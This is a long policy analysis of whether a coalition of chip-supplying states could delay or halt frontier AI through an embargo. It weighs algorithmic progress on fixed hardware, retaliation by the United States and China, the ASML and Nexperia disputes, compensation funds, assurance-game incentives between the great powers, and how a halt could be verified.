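A coalition that wants to coerce a government should announce its threat and leave time for an answer, since many of the targets that give in do so before sanctions begin. But a coalition that wants to deny developers chips should act without warning. It could partly avoid this conflict by capping chip exports at their current level when talks open. The stock of chips would then grow about 1.9-fold in a year of talks, compared with 2.5-fold without the cap.

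### Getting more from the same chips

A frontier project could grow for some time by taking over chips that other people use. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used 10–15%. If its share rose from 12.5% to 50%, its computing power would quadruple, about the same growth as in each of the previous two years.

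The five could not all do this, and the other users would object. Many of the remaining chips are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, run smaller companies' models or serve customers outside the technology industry. A government that treated AI as a matter of survival could requisition these chips, but an American president would have to take them from some of the country's largest companies.

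Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research, which becomes easier as the cost of running models falls. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. If a developer used half of its chips for customers and the cost fell ninefold, it could provide the same service with less than 6% of its chips and put the rest into research.

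Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer that moved chips to research during an embargo would turn away paying customers when it might also be losing foreign sales. Some past efficiency gains also came from newer chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Developers who could no longer buy new hardware would lose part of that gain.

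### Better algorithms

Training methods also improve, so a developer can build a more capable model with the same chips. Researchers account for both computing power and better methods with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips do the work of three times as many.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold, and Barnett gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. The top of Barnett's range measures how fast others catch up with a level of performance that someone has already reached. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic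 progress might actually be 60 per year* objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods that later developers could easily improve on.

Even threefold annual progress in algorithms would give a ninefold gain in two years, more than the 6.3-fold growth in chips that a complete embargo would prevent. But developers also need chips to test ideas for better algorithms.

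How many chips researchers need to develop better algorithms is disputed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power went into the research paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

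He counted only published experiments, leaving out failed ones and later tests of whether a method still helped in a large model. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab instead weighed innovations by importance, and report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

The two findings are compatible if most innovations are small and take little compute to develop, while a few that take a lot produce most of the gain. But an embargo would be far less restrictive than the eight-chip limit. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and would keep them all. Its researchers could still run very large experiments but could not keep making them larger every year.

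Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much growing scale contributes to efficiency gains. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) Some methods help only at a large scale. Without the benefit of growing scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 8, so the gain over two years falls from eightfold to about 3.6-fold. Even that may be too high, because almost all of the progress in the slower estimate came from one change, the adoption of the transformer design that today's language models use.

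### Forecasts of slower compute growth

METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, predicted that limits on compute would slow this growth somewhat and that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the difference.

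Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to put numbers on the delay. They treated the time horizon as a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Their equation for progress in algorithms is:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, and λ (lambda) measures how much running more experiments helps. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Since compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, the three researchers derived a long-run rule that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

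Part of the model was checked on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. As predicted, each proportional increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by a similar proportion. But two families are limited evidence, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest language models.

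The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. In a version of the forecast where extra compute brings diminishing returns, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

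That forecast concerns a developer whose compute still grows. Taken literally, the rule would mean that progress stops under a complete embargo, but it describes only the long run. With E held constant, the equation lets algorithms go on improving at a falling rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year, a growth rate of 1.265 in logarithmic terms. Solving the equation from that starting point gives the total improvement after t years:

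(1 + 1.265 × β × t)^(1/β)

On a fixed set of chips, algorithms would improve about 3.5-fold in the first two years if β is 1, and about fivefold if it is 0.5. At the earlier pace they would have improved more than twelvefold, and training compute would have grown as well. On their estimates, a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold, so two years on fixed chips would roughly double it. On the earlier trend it would have grown almost elevenfold.

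### AI systems as researchers

The calculation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that experiments, not ideas, limit progress. Adding human staff made little difference, with halved compute growth cutting progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI researchers could multiply far faster than people can be hired. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of the coding-agent work used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month.

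An embargo cannot easily stop a project from improving its algorithms on chips it already has. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run it. He warns that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms on existing hardware. Better algorithms would then produce AI systems that are better at research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this feedback loop with the compute for experiments held constant.

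The limit is again the number of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes it with a standard formula from economics, in which extra research labour helps less and less if compute stays fixed. With labour and compute given equal weight, the pace of progress relative to today's is:

(0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour, and both start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and compute is unchanged, ten times as much labour speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and a hundred times as much speeds it up sixfold. No amount of extra labour could make progress more than 32 times as fast. A lower ρ would mean a lower ceiling, and nobody has measured its value for AI research.

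The table shows the earlier calculation redone with the sixfold figure, assuming that training compute stays fixed and that the speed-up applies from the first day.

| Research during two years without new chips | Growth in time horizon | Lag behind the 2019–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Past pace, β = 1 | 1.8-fold | 18 months |
| Past pace, β = 0.5 | 2.1-fold | 17 months |
| Six times as fast, β = 1 | 3.5-fold | 11 months |
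| Six times as fast, β = 0.5 | 7-fold | 4 months |

These figures are illustrative, since the values of β are assumptions and the other estimates come from models up to 2025. AI systems doing research would also have sped up progress without an embargo, so the last two rows understate how far an embargo would set developers back. The figures show that the delay could be large or slight, depending mainly on how much research AI can do by itself. A developer that quadrupled its training compute by taking over other users' chips would gain roughly another six months of progress on the old trend.

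### A halt or a delay?

A chip embargo alone could not stop frontier AI within the first few years. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 41 hours if the company used all of them at 40% of their top speed. An embargo would not stop a training run of that size or prevent the company from repeating it with better methods.

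To halt frontier AI, someone would have to control the existing chips and the research. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside monitored sites. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, which Barnett thinks governments would need to do to restrain progress for more than a few months. Only the governments of the countries where developers work could enforce such rules, so a coalition of smaller states would still have to persuade or coerce those governments.

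Over a longer period, an embargo could come closer to halting progress. If AI researchers contributed little and new ideas became much harder to find, a fixed and slowly failing stock of chips might hold back progress for decades. But the coalition would have to keep the embargo almost complete throughout, while the United States and China tried to build the missing parts of the supply chain themselves.

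For the first few years, the coalition could realistically aim only for a delay. Two years after a complete embargo imposed without warning, American developers might be more than a year behind where they would otherwise have been if people still did most of the research, but only some months behind if AI had taken over much of it. An embargo on new chipmaking machines alone would slow them less, because computing power would almost triple over the same two years even if chip output never rose.

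## Could the coalition withstand retaliation?

An embargo would take years to have most of its effect, and the United States and China could retaliate in the meantime. They could impose countersanctions, cut off services and protection that smaller states rely on, or offer a separate deal to whichever member was suffering most.

### How often stronger targets retaliate

Mertens has studied this risk most directly. He split the 1,412 cases in TIES, which run from 1945 to 2005, into 2,007 sender-target pairs. The sender had a smaller economy than the target in 494 of these pairs, and the United States was the target in 161 of those.

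TIES does not record which sanctions were retaliation, so Mertens counted any that the target imposed on the sender within 365 days. This method can include sanctions from an unrelated dispute, and it misses later retaliation. His main analysis contains 73 countersanctions, from disputes such as those between the United States and Japan over beef and between Russia and Ukraine over gas.

States that fear retaliation may threaten sanctions but never impose them, which would leave mostly disputes with a lower risk of retaliation in the data. Mertens therefore estimated two equations together, one predicting whether a threat led to sanctions and the other whether the target then retaliated. Weaker senders were less likely to carry out a threat. But a simpler model that left out threats gave almost the same estimate of how much a sender's weakness raises the risk of retaliation, so this kind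 of selection does not seem to explain the result.

The table shows the predicted chance of countersanctions once a sender has imposed sanctions.

| Size of the sender's economy | No international organisation backs the sanctions | An international organisation backs them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the four states that could stop nearly all new AI chips, have a combined economy of about $8 trillion, a little over a quarter the size of the US economy. They would therefore fall in the lower row.

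Backing from an international organisation could reduce the risk of retaliation in two ways. The target has to consider that other members may join in if the dispute escalates, and retaliation looks less justified to other governments and to the target's own public. But organisations might also prefer to back sanctions that the target would not have retaliated against anyway. Mertens tested for this with a model that also predicted which sanctions would win backing. In another test, he followed each pair of countries from five years before the sanctions to five years after. In both tests, backing was still associated with less retaliation against weak countries that imposed sanctions, although in the second the benefit was not statistically clear for countries with equal economies.

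The risk of retaliation in the study was low on average, but no statistical model can show what a particular government would have done. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford therefore overstates the result when it writes in its summary that smaller states can sanction larger powers "without inviting retaliation" if an organisation supports them.

Besides the 1973 oil embargo and the meat-labelling dispute, Mertens gives two recent examples. In 2018 Saudi Arabia froze new trade with Canada and ordered thousands of its students home after Canada criticised its arrests of activists. Two regional organisations supported the Saudis. Canada's economy was about twice as large as Saudi Arabia's, but Canada did not retaliate. In 2024 Colombia stopped exporting coal to Israel over the war in Gaza, citing orders of the International Court of Justice, and Israel did not retaliate. Both targets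 could tolerate the measures without retaliating, but the United States would find that much harder if an embargo held back one of its largest industries month after month.

### Why cases up to 2005 may mislead

The 12.2% figure averages all kinds of disputes, many of them about ordinary trade. A demand to halt frontier AI would be far more provocative, so without backing the coalition should expect both the United States and China to retaliate. The study is more useful for showing that backing helps than for predicting how either government would respond.

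China has also changed since the data end. Its economy was less than a fifth the size of the American one in 2005 and is now about two-thirds. Liu and Mertens, in *The Target Strikes Back*, note that China and Russia used to condemn sanctions as illegitimate interference in a state's affairs, but that both passed laws in 2021 on adopting their own sanctions.

The American government cares less about international organisations than it did. Mertens himself points out that it announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and UNESCO in 2025. If a government already ignores such bodies, their disapproval will do little to stop it retaliating. During the Greenland dispute, the United States threatened tariffs against allies that had imposed no sanctions on it.

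The coalition would also have to find an organisation to back its sanctions. In his main analysis, Mertens did not count an EU decision as outside backing for the EU's own sanctions, because its members impose sanctions as one body, but the results held when he did count it. He also found less retaliation when he looked separately at sanctions supported by the WTO, the OECD and OPEC, the oil exporters' group. OPEC is the most relevant of these because the coalition could set up a similar group of chip suppliers. But OPEC had years to establish itself, and a group founded to run one embargo would start with no standing.

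### The American pressure on ASML

From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China. Dylan gives this sequence for the talks, based on his interviews with former officials.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and their governments reach an unpublished deal |
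| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most precise immersion machines |
| September 2023 | New Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over some less precise ASML machines too |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for the most precise machines |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of the less precise machines, and the American claim lapses |
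| December 2024 | The United States adds controls on ASML machines re-exported from other countries |

Some of this suggests that the Dutch had leverage. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, and Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said allies had wanted to see that America had "skin in the game". China's share of ASML's revenue then rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The American claim of October 2023 even helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

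Dylan thinks these concessions matter less than they first appear to. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hurt Chinese chipmaking. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained and the Dutch revoked the licences. Several of the American officials later thought they should have pushed harder from the start.

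American officials had held back mainly because President Biden had promised to repair America's alliances. Some had also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Fear of Dutch retaliation was not a reason for their restraint. A different president might not hold back.

The talks also exposed a gap between the Dutch government and ASML. The number of machines going to China surprised ministers in The Hague, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. An AI coalition would need companies like ASML to enforce an embargo against their own best customers.

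### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control a sale between two foreign companies. For example, a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in China can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of factory equipment that is itself such a product. Newer versions also cover some machines because they contain such a chip.

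The officials then look at where the product is going and who will use it, because each version of the rule applies only to particular countries, companies or uses. If the sale meets both tests, the seller needs an American licence, even though the product has never been in the United States. A company that sells without one risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its American suppliers. In 2020 the American government used the rule to stop TSMC making advanced chips for Huawei, and TSMC obeyed although Huawei was one of its biggest customers.

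Under a separate rule, which the United States applied to ASML in October 2023, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. For the ASML machines it covered, Washington lowered the threshold to zero, so a single controlled part was enough to require a licence.

Both rules let the US government forbid sales but not compel them, so it could not use them to make ASML deliver machines or TSMC deliver chips. It could use them to retaliate, for example by forbidding Japanese and European companies to supply TSMC with anything made using American technology. Companies that obeyed would break the coalition's own supply chain, while those that refused would risk losing access to the American software and components that their products use.

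An American threat to shut down TSMC's factories would become more credible after an embargo began. At present a shutdown would hurt Nvidia, but if TSMC had already stopped serving Nvidia, the United States would have less to lose. The coalition would therefore have a reason to keep supplying processors for American phones and cars, since a shutdown would cut those off too.

### Three conditions for leverage

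Dylan concludes that a middle power can use a chokepoint against a great power only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls something the great power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that thing would cost the great power more than withholding it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, both in the same industry and in other fields.

The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so the Dutch economy would suffer quickly if ASML's sales collapsed. According to guywj's *The Limits of Leverage*, the company sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year to a handful of markets and improves them by working closely with its customers. Losing even one of those markets could weaken the technical lead that gives the Netherlands its leverage.

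A coalition of four would meet the first condition much better, at least against the United States. It might meet the second in dollars, since American companies have committed hundreds of billions to data centres that would be short of chips. But Taiwan would lose far more than the United States relative to the size of its economy, because chips and servers make up much of its exports. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Japan and South Korea each sell a little under a fifth of their exports to the United States and a similar share to China, so retaliation by both could threaten more than a third of their exports.

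### What the United States could cut off

#### AI and cloud services

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that its tests had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

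Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone using shared cloud systems, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access without notice. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

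By 25 June the dispute had begun to ease. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. Talks between Brussels and Washington had not yet restored European access. A later version of Fable was publicly available by November.

The governments that had lost access talked about building their own AI rather than retaliating. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes calls in France for more support for Mistral. A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. These plans would make Europe harder to threaten, but would also create more frontier developers, which a coalition seeking a halt would not want.

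Cutting off access to the newest models would be a weak form of retaliation, because the coalition wants companies to stop making more capable ones anyway. American AI companies would also lose foreign customers and the income that pays for their next models. A wider cut-off that included cloud computing would be much more serious. According to official European figures cited by Nolan, the EU relies on suppliers outside it for 70% of its cloud computing. If American providers suspended those services, companies and public offices that have nothing to do with frontier AI could stop working.

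#### Finance

Most large international banks need access to dollars, so they avoid customers under American sanctions wherever those customers are. The United States could freeze a chip company's dollar assets or bar banks from dealing with it.

European law has protected companies poorly against American sanctions. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to obey them. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. An embargo on the United States itself would put European companies under greater pressure, since many of them have factories, shareholders and customers there.

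Financial sanctions on ASML or TSMC would be the harshest step, but they would also hurt American companies that need their products. So Washington would probably start with tariffs or measures against officials and smaller companies, and keep the financial sanctions as a threat.

#### Defence

American troops help defend Japan and South Korea, the Netherlands relies on NATO, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. Washington could apply pressure without ending an alliance, by delaying arms deliveries, moving troops or being less clear about whether it would fight. Similar pressure helped persuade South Korea to cancel its plutonium plant in 1976.

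Taiwan would be in the worst position. An embargo on both great powers would anger China, which claims Taiwan's territory, and the United States, the only country likely to help defend it. If American support became doubtful, Chinese leaders might see an opportunity to attack. Losing that support could therefore hurt Taiwan more than any tariff, and other coalition members could do little to replace it.

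### What China could cut off

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 shows how quickly China can hurt industries far from AI. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over the company's main decisions because it feared that management was moving technology and production to China. Days later, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

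Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent most of them to China for packaging. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that carmakers around the world were short of chips within weeks. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow exports again after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

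The Netherlands controls the chip industry's most advanced machines, but a shortage of basic chips forced it to back down within two months. Threatening to stop servicing ASML's machines in China might have been an effective reply, but the Netherlands did not try it. Gore-Langton points out that this would have been risky because Chinese factories make a large share of the world's ordinary chips. Many of those factories could stall without maintenance, which would also harm European and Japanese manufacturers.

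A coalition that cut off China's chip factories would face a shortage of ordinary chips even before Beijing retaliated. Its members would need stocks of those chips and a plan for making more elsewhere. They would also need stocks of rare earths and magnets, since China could refuse export licences for them, as it did in 2025.

### Pax Silica and the ties to Washington

The states with the strongest chokepoints have been moving closer to the United States, at least on paper. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a non-binding grouping that aims to secure supplies of AI, chips and minerals. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described it in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, as part of a plan to "win the AI race". Members therefore belong to a group founded by a country that wants to speed up the technology the coalition would try to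 stop.

By June 2026 the members of Pax Silica included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan was not listed. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They also support cooperation in enforcing rules that protect sensitive technology.

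The Dutch decision to join shows that countries can have mixed motives. The Netherlands had attended the launch but waited to sign until the European Commission did. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed on a trip to Washington whose main purpose was to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped to persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

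The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, threatens up to $9 billion of ASML's sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December to object, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect. Dutch politicians are defending ASML's sales by appealing to the American lead over China. To join an AI embargo, they would have to give up far more sales and abandon that argument.

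In August, Reuters obtained a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed a looser statement on AI in June. The draft says that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework, and warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*). Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had joined both. Reuters could not find out when the United States would send the letter or whether the text would change first.

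On 15 November Japan, South Korea and seven other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they promised to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI, including ports, energy networks and chipmaking materials. The signatories also agreed on the importance of addressing economic coercion and supply disruptions, and a Japanese or South Korean embargo on AI chips would be both. According to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-written market note, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week.

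None of these texts would legally stop a member from joining an embargo, but their practical effects matter more. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one each on supply chains and security, where American officials would have a good chance of noticing preparations for an embargo. Members have also agreed to reduce their dependence on single suppliers. They mainly mean China, but new factories in India or the Gulf could also weaken Taiwanese and Japanese chokepoints.

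These ties are still loose. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not settle how governments will carry out their promises. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but the outlet could not establish how much Congress had provided. Even the full $250 million is very little compared with the chip sales at stake, so members stay mainly for the American market and American protection.

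Membership also hurts a country's standing with Beijing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. If the same countries later announced an embargo on both great powers, Chinese leaders might see it as an American plan and doubt that anyone would enforce it against the United States.

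### Could Europe use its Anti-Coercion Instrument?

The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023 to defend itself against countries that use trade or investment to force a change of policy. If the United States imposed tariffs to make the Netherlands resume EUV exports, the EU could treat them as coercion. The instrument would then allow it to retaliate with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and other measures.

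The European Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member states then have about two months to decide whether coercion has taken place. After that, the Commission must seek a negotiated solution before it can retaliate. Ordinary EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, but this decision needs only a qualified majority, so one member state cannot block the process alone. A qualified majority is at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population.

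The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could make retaliation against the Netherlands or Germany more expensive, particularly if the EU restricted American digital services. Europeans buy a lot from American technology companies, and some of that money pays for frontier AI. The EU had never used the instrument when Trump dropped his Greenland tariffs in January 2026.

An AI embargo would be a weaker basis for using it than the Greenland dispute, in which Europe was defending a member's territory. The United States would say that Europe had started the coercion and that American tariffs were a fair response, and some European governments might agree. The EU would also be slow, since its procedure could take more than half a year, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models on the day of the American order. The coalition could shorten the delay by preparing the case and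 a list of targets in advance, as the EU had done with its retaliatory tariffs before the Greenland dispute.

This protection does not cover Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. The EU could coordinate its response with them, but it would need a separate political agreement to treat an attack on South Korean exports as an attack on its own.

### Sharing the cost

A target of the sanctions can concentrate its retaliation on one member of the coalition until that member leaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States can impose losses of $60 billion a year and that each of four members would tolerate losses of up to $20 billion. If Washington spreads the losses evenly, each member loses $15 billion and all four stay. If it imposes all $60 billion on South Korea, South Korea leaves. A compensation fund that shares the losses equally would bring each member's loss back to $15 billion,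 whichever member Washington targeted.

The fund would also have to cover lost sales. TSMC's revenue exceeded $120 billion in 2025, and more than half came from the category that includes AI chips. Even if the fund replaced only the profit on those sales, it would probably need tens of billions of dollars a year for TSMC alone. Chowdhry and colleagues calculated a fund of $4.8 billion for the coalition against Russia.

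The four members could afford a fund of $50 billion a year, which would be about 0.6% of their combined economies. Persuading their voters would be harder, since Japanese and Dutch taxpayers would be paying Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies not to sell chips. Each government would also have a reason to exaggerate its losses, so the members would need to agree on how to measure losses.

A compensation fund could make up for lost exports, but it could not replace American troops or weapons. Losing those would be the most dangerous form of retaliation for Taiwan and, to a lesser extent, South Korea. Europe and Japan might send Taiwan more arms, but building a credible defence would take years.

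### Acting together and staying together

If all members began the embargo at once, none would face retaliation for acting before the others. Each parliament could pass a law that took effect only once all the others had passed the same one. But the laws would be public, so before the embargo began, the United States and China could stockpile chips or threaten whichever parliament was due to vote last.

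The coalition might also sanction one great power first so that it faced only one opponent. If it started with the United States, China might welcome the embargo and keep supplying rare earths to the countries that imposed it. But the American government would have less reason to stop developing frontier AI while China could continue.

Members could agree on penalties for leaving. Drezner's work suggests that the threat of sanctions on a former member is weak. A deposit paid in advance would be easier to enforce, because the fund would keep the money. The deposit would have to be large, since $10 billion would not hold a member that could save $15 billion a year by leaving. The United States could also offer to reimburse a departing member for its lost deposit.

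A chip coalition would have a penalty for leaving that earlier coalitions lacked. If South Korea left, ASML and Japanese suppliers would have to stop supplying its factories, because otherwise South Korean chips would defeat the embargo. This would make the threat more believable than a punishment meant only as an example to other members. But the cutoff would work slowly, and the South Korean government might decide that damage to its chip industry was a smaller risk than losing its American ally.

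## Would a great power give up frontier AI under sanctions?

If an embargo only delayed frontier AI, the US and Chinese governments would still decide whether to stop. Their decision might depend less on the size of the sanctions than on what leaders expected from the AI race and whether each government believed the other would stop too.

### What the race is worth to a government

Under the earlier condition, a government gives in when the pressure it expects to escape by complying, q × (1 − s) × L, exceeds V, the value it places on the policy. For frontier AI, V is the value the government places on an uncertain payoff.

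Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions would cost a great power a total of 15% of one year's GDP, after it had replaced what it could. Its leaders are sure that stopping would end the sanctions, but they see a 10% chance that staying in the race will bring a gain worth two years' GDP. The expected gain from staying is 20% of a year's GDP, which is more than the 15% loss, so they accept the sanctions and stay in the race.

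If the same leaders also see a 5% chance that frontier AI will cause a disaster costing two years' GDP, the value of racing falls by 10 points to 10%, and they stop. But if they see only a 50% chance that the coalition will keep its promise to lift the sanctions, the pressure is worth 7.5% to them and they carry on.

For the United States, 15% of GDP is about $4.5 trillion. Spread over three years, that would be 5% of GDP a year, close to the average cost in the cases Hufbauer and colleagues collected where sanctions succeeded with a major non-military demand. It is unclear whether a chip embargo could do that much damage.

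Raising leaders' estimate of the chance of disaster could be cheaper than imposing sanctions. In the example, each percentage point added to that estimate deters them as much as sanctions costing 2% of GDP, or $600 billion for the United States. Sanctions change the outcome only for leaders who put the chance between 2.5% and 10%, because those below that range would continue despite sanctions and those above it would stop without them.

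Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, a far greater loss than two years' GDP. A leader who accepted that figure should not need sanctions to stop. Since the race continues, leaders presumably either don't accept it or think stopping would not reduce the danger because somebody else would continue.

### Two targets

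A government that stops avoids the disaster only if its rival stops as well. To see how this changes the calculation, suppose the loser loses whatever the winner gains. A power racing alone has a 10% chance of winning, and if both race, each has a 5% chance. The chance of disaster is 5% as long as anyone races, and a disaster costs each power two years' GDP. The table shows a power's expected gain or loss as a percentage of one year's GDP.

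| What the power does | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −30 |
| Continues without sanctions | +10 | −10 |
| Continues under sanctions costing 15% | −5 | −25 |

Without sanctions, the two powers face another prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing to develop frontier AI whether or not its rival stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. With sanctions on both, each does better by stopping if its rival stops, but still does better by continuing if its rival continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each power has reason to stop only if it can rely on the other to stop too.

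With these numbers, a power would stop if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to stop too. Sanctions costing it 18% would lower that threshold to 20%. It would stop regardless of what its rival did only if the sanctions cost it more than 20%.

Sanctions on one power alone would therefore have to be much heavier, and if they worked, they would help the other power. If the coalition forced the United States out of the race, China's expected result would rise from −10 to +10.

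Uneven sanctions cause the same problem. The supply chain gives smaller states more leverage over the United States than over China. If sanctions cost the United States 15% but China only 5%, China would keep developing frontier AI regardless of what the United States did, so the United States would continue too. The coalition would do better to find more ways to hurt China than to add pressure on the United States.

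*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that even purely self-interested states would benefit strategically from controlling its development. In its example, leaders who put the chance of disaster above 10% would stop without sanctions if they were confident that their rival would too. Otherwise they would still race, because stopping alone would expose them to both the disaster and defeat.

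### Verifying a halt

Each government would need to know that it could detect a rival's secret project before that project produced a decisive lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Monitoring that took a year to uncover a violation would therefore be of little use.

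The plan would have intelligence and law enforcement agencies locate existing AI chips and inspectors track new ones from the factory. Training runs too small for the ban would still need approval and monitoring if they used more than 10^22 operations. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, because inspectors can learn little about progress in algorithms by counting chips.

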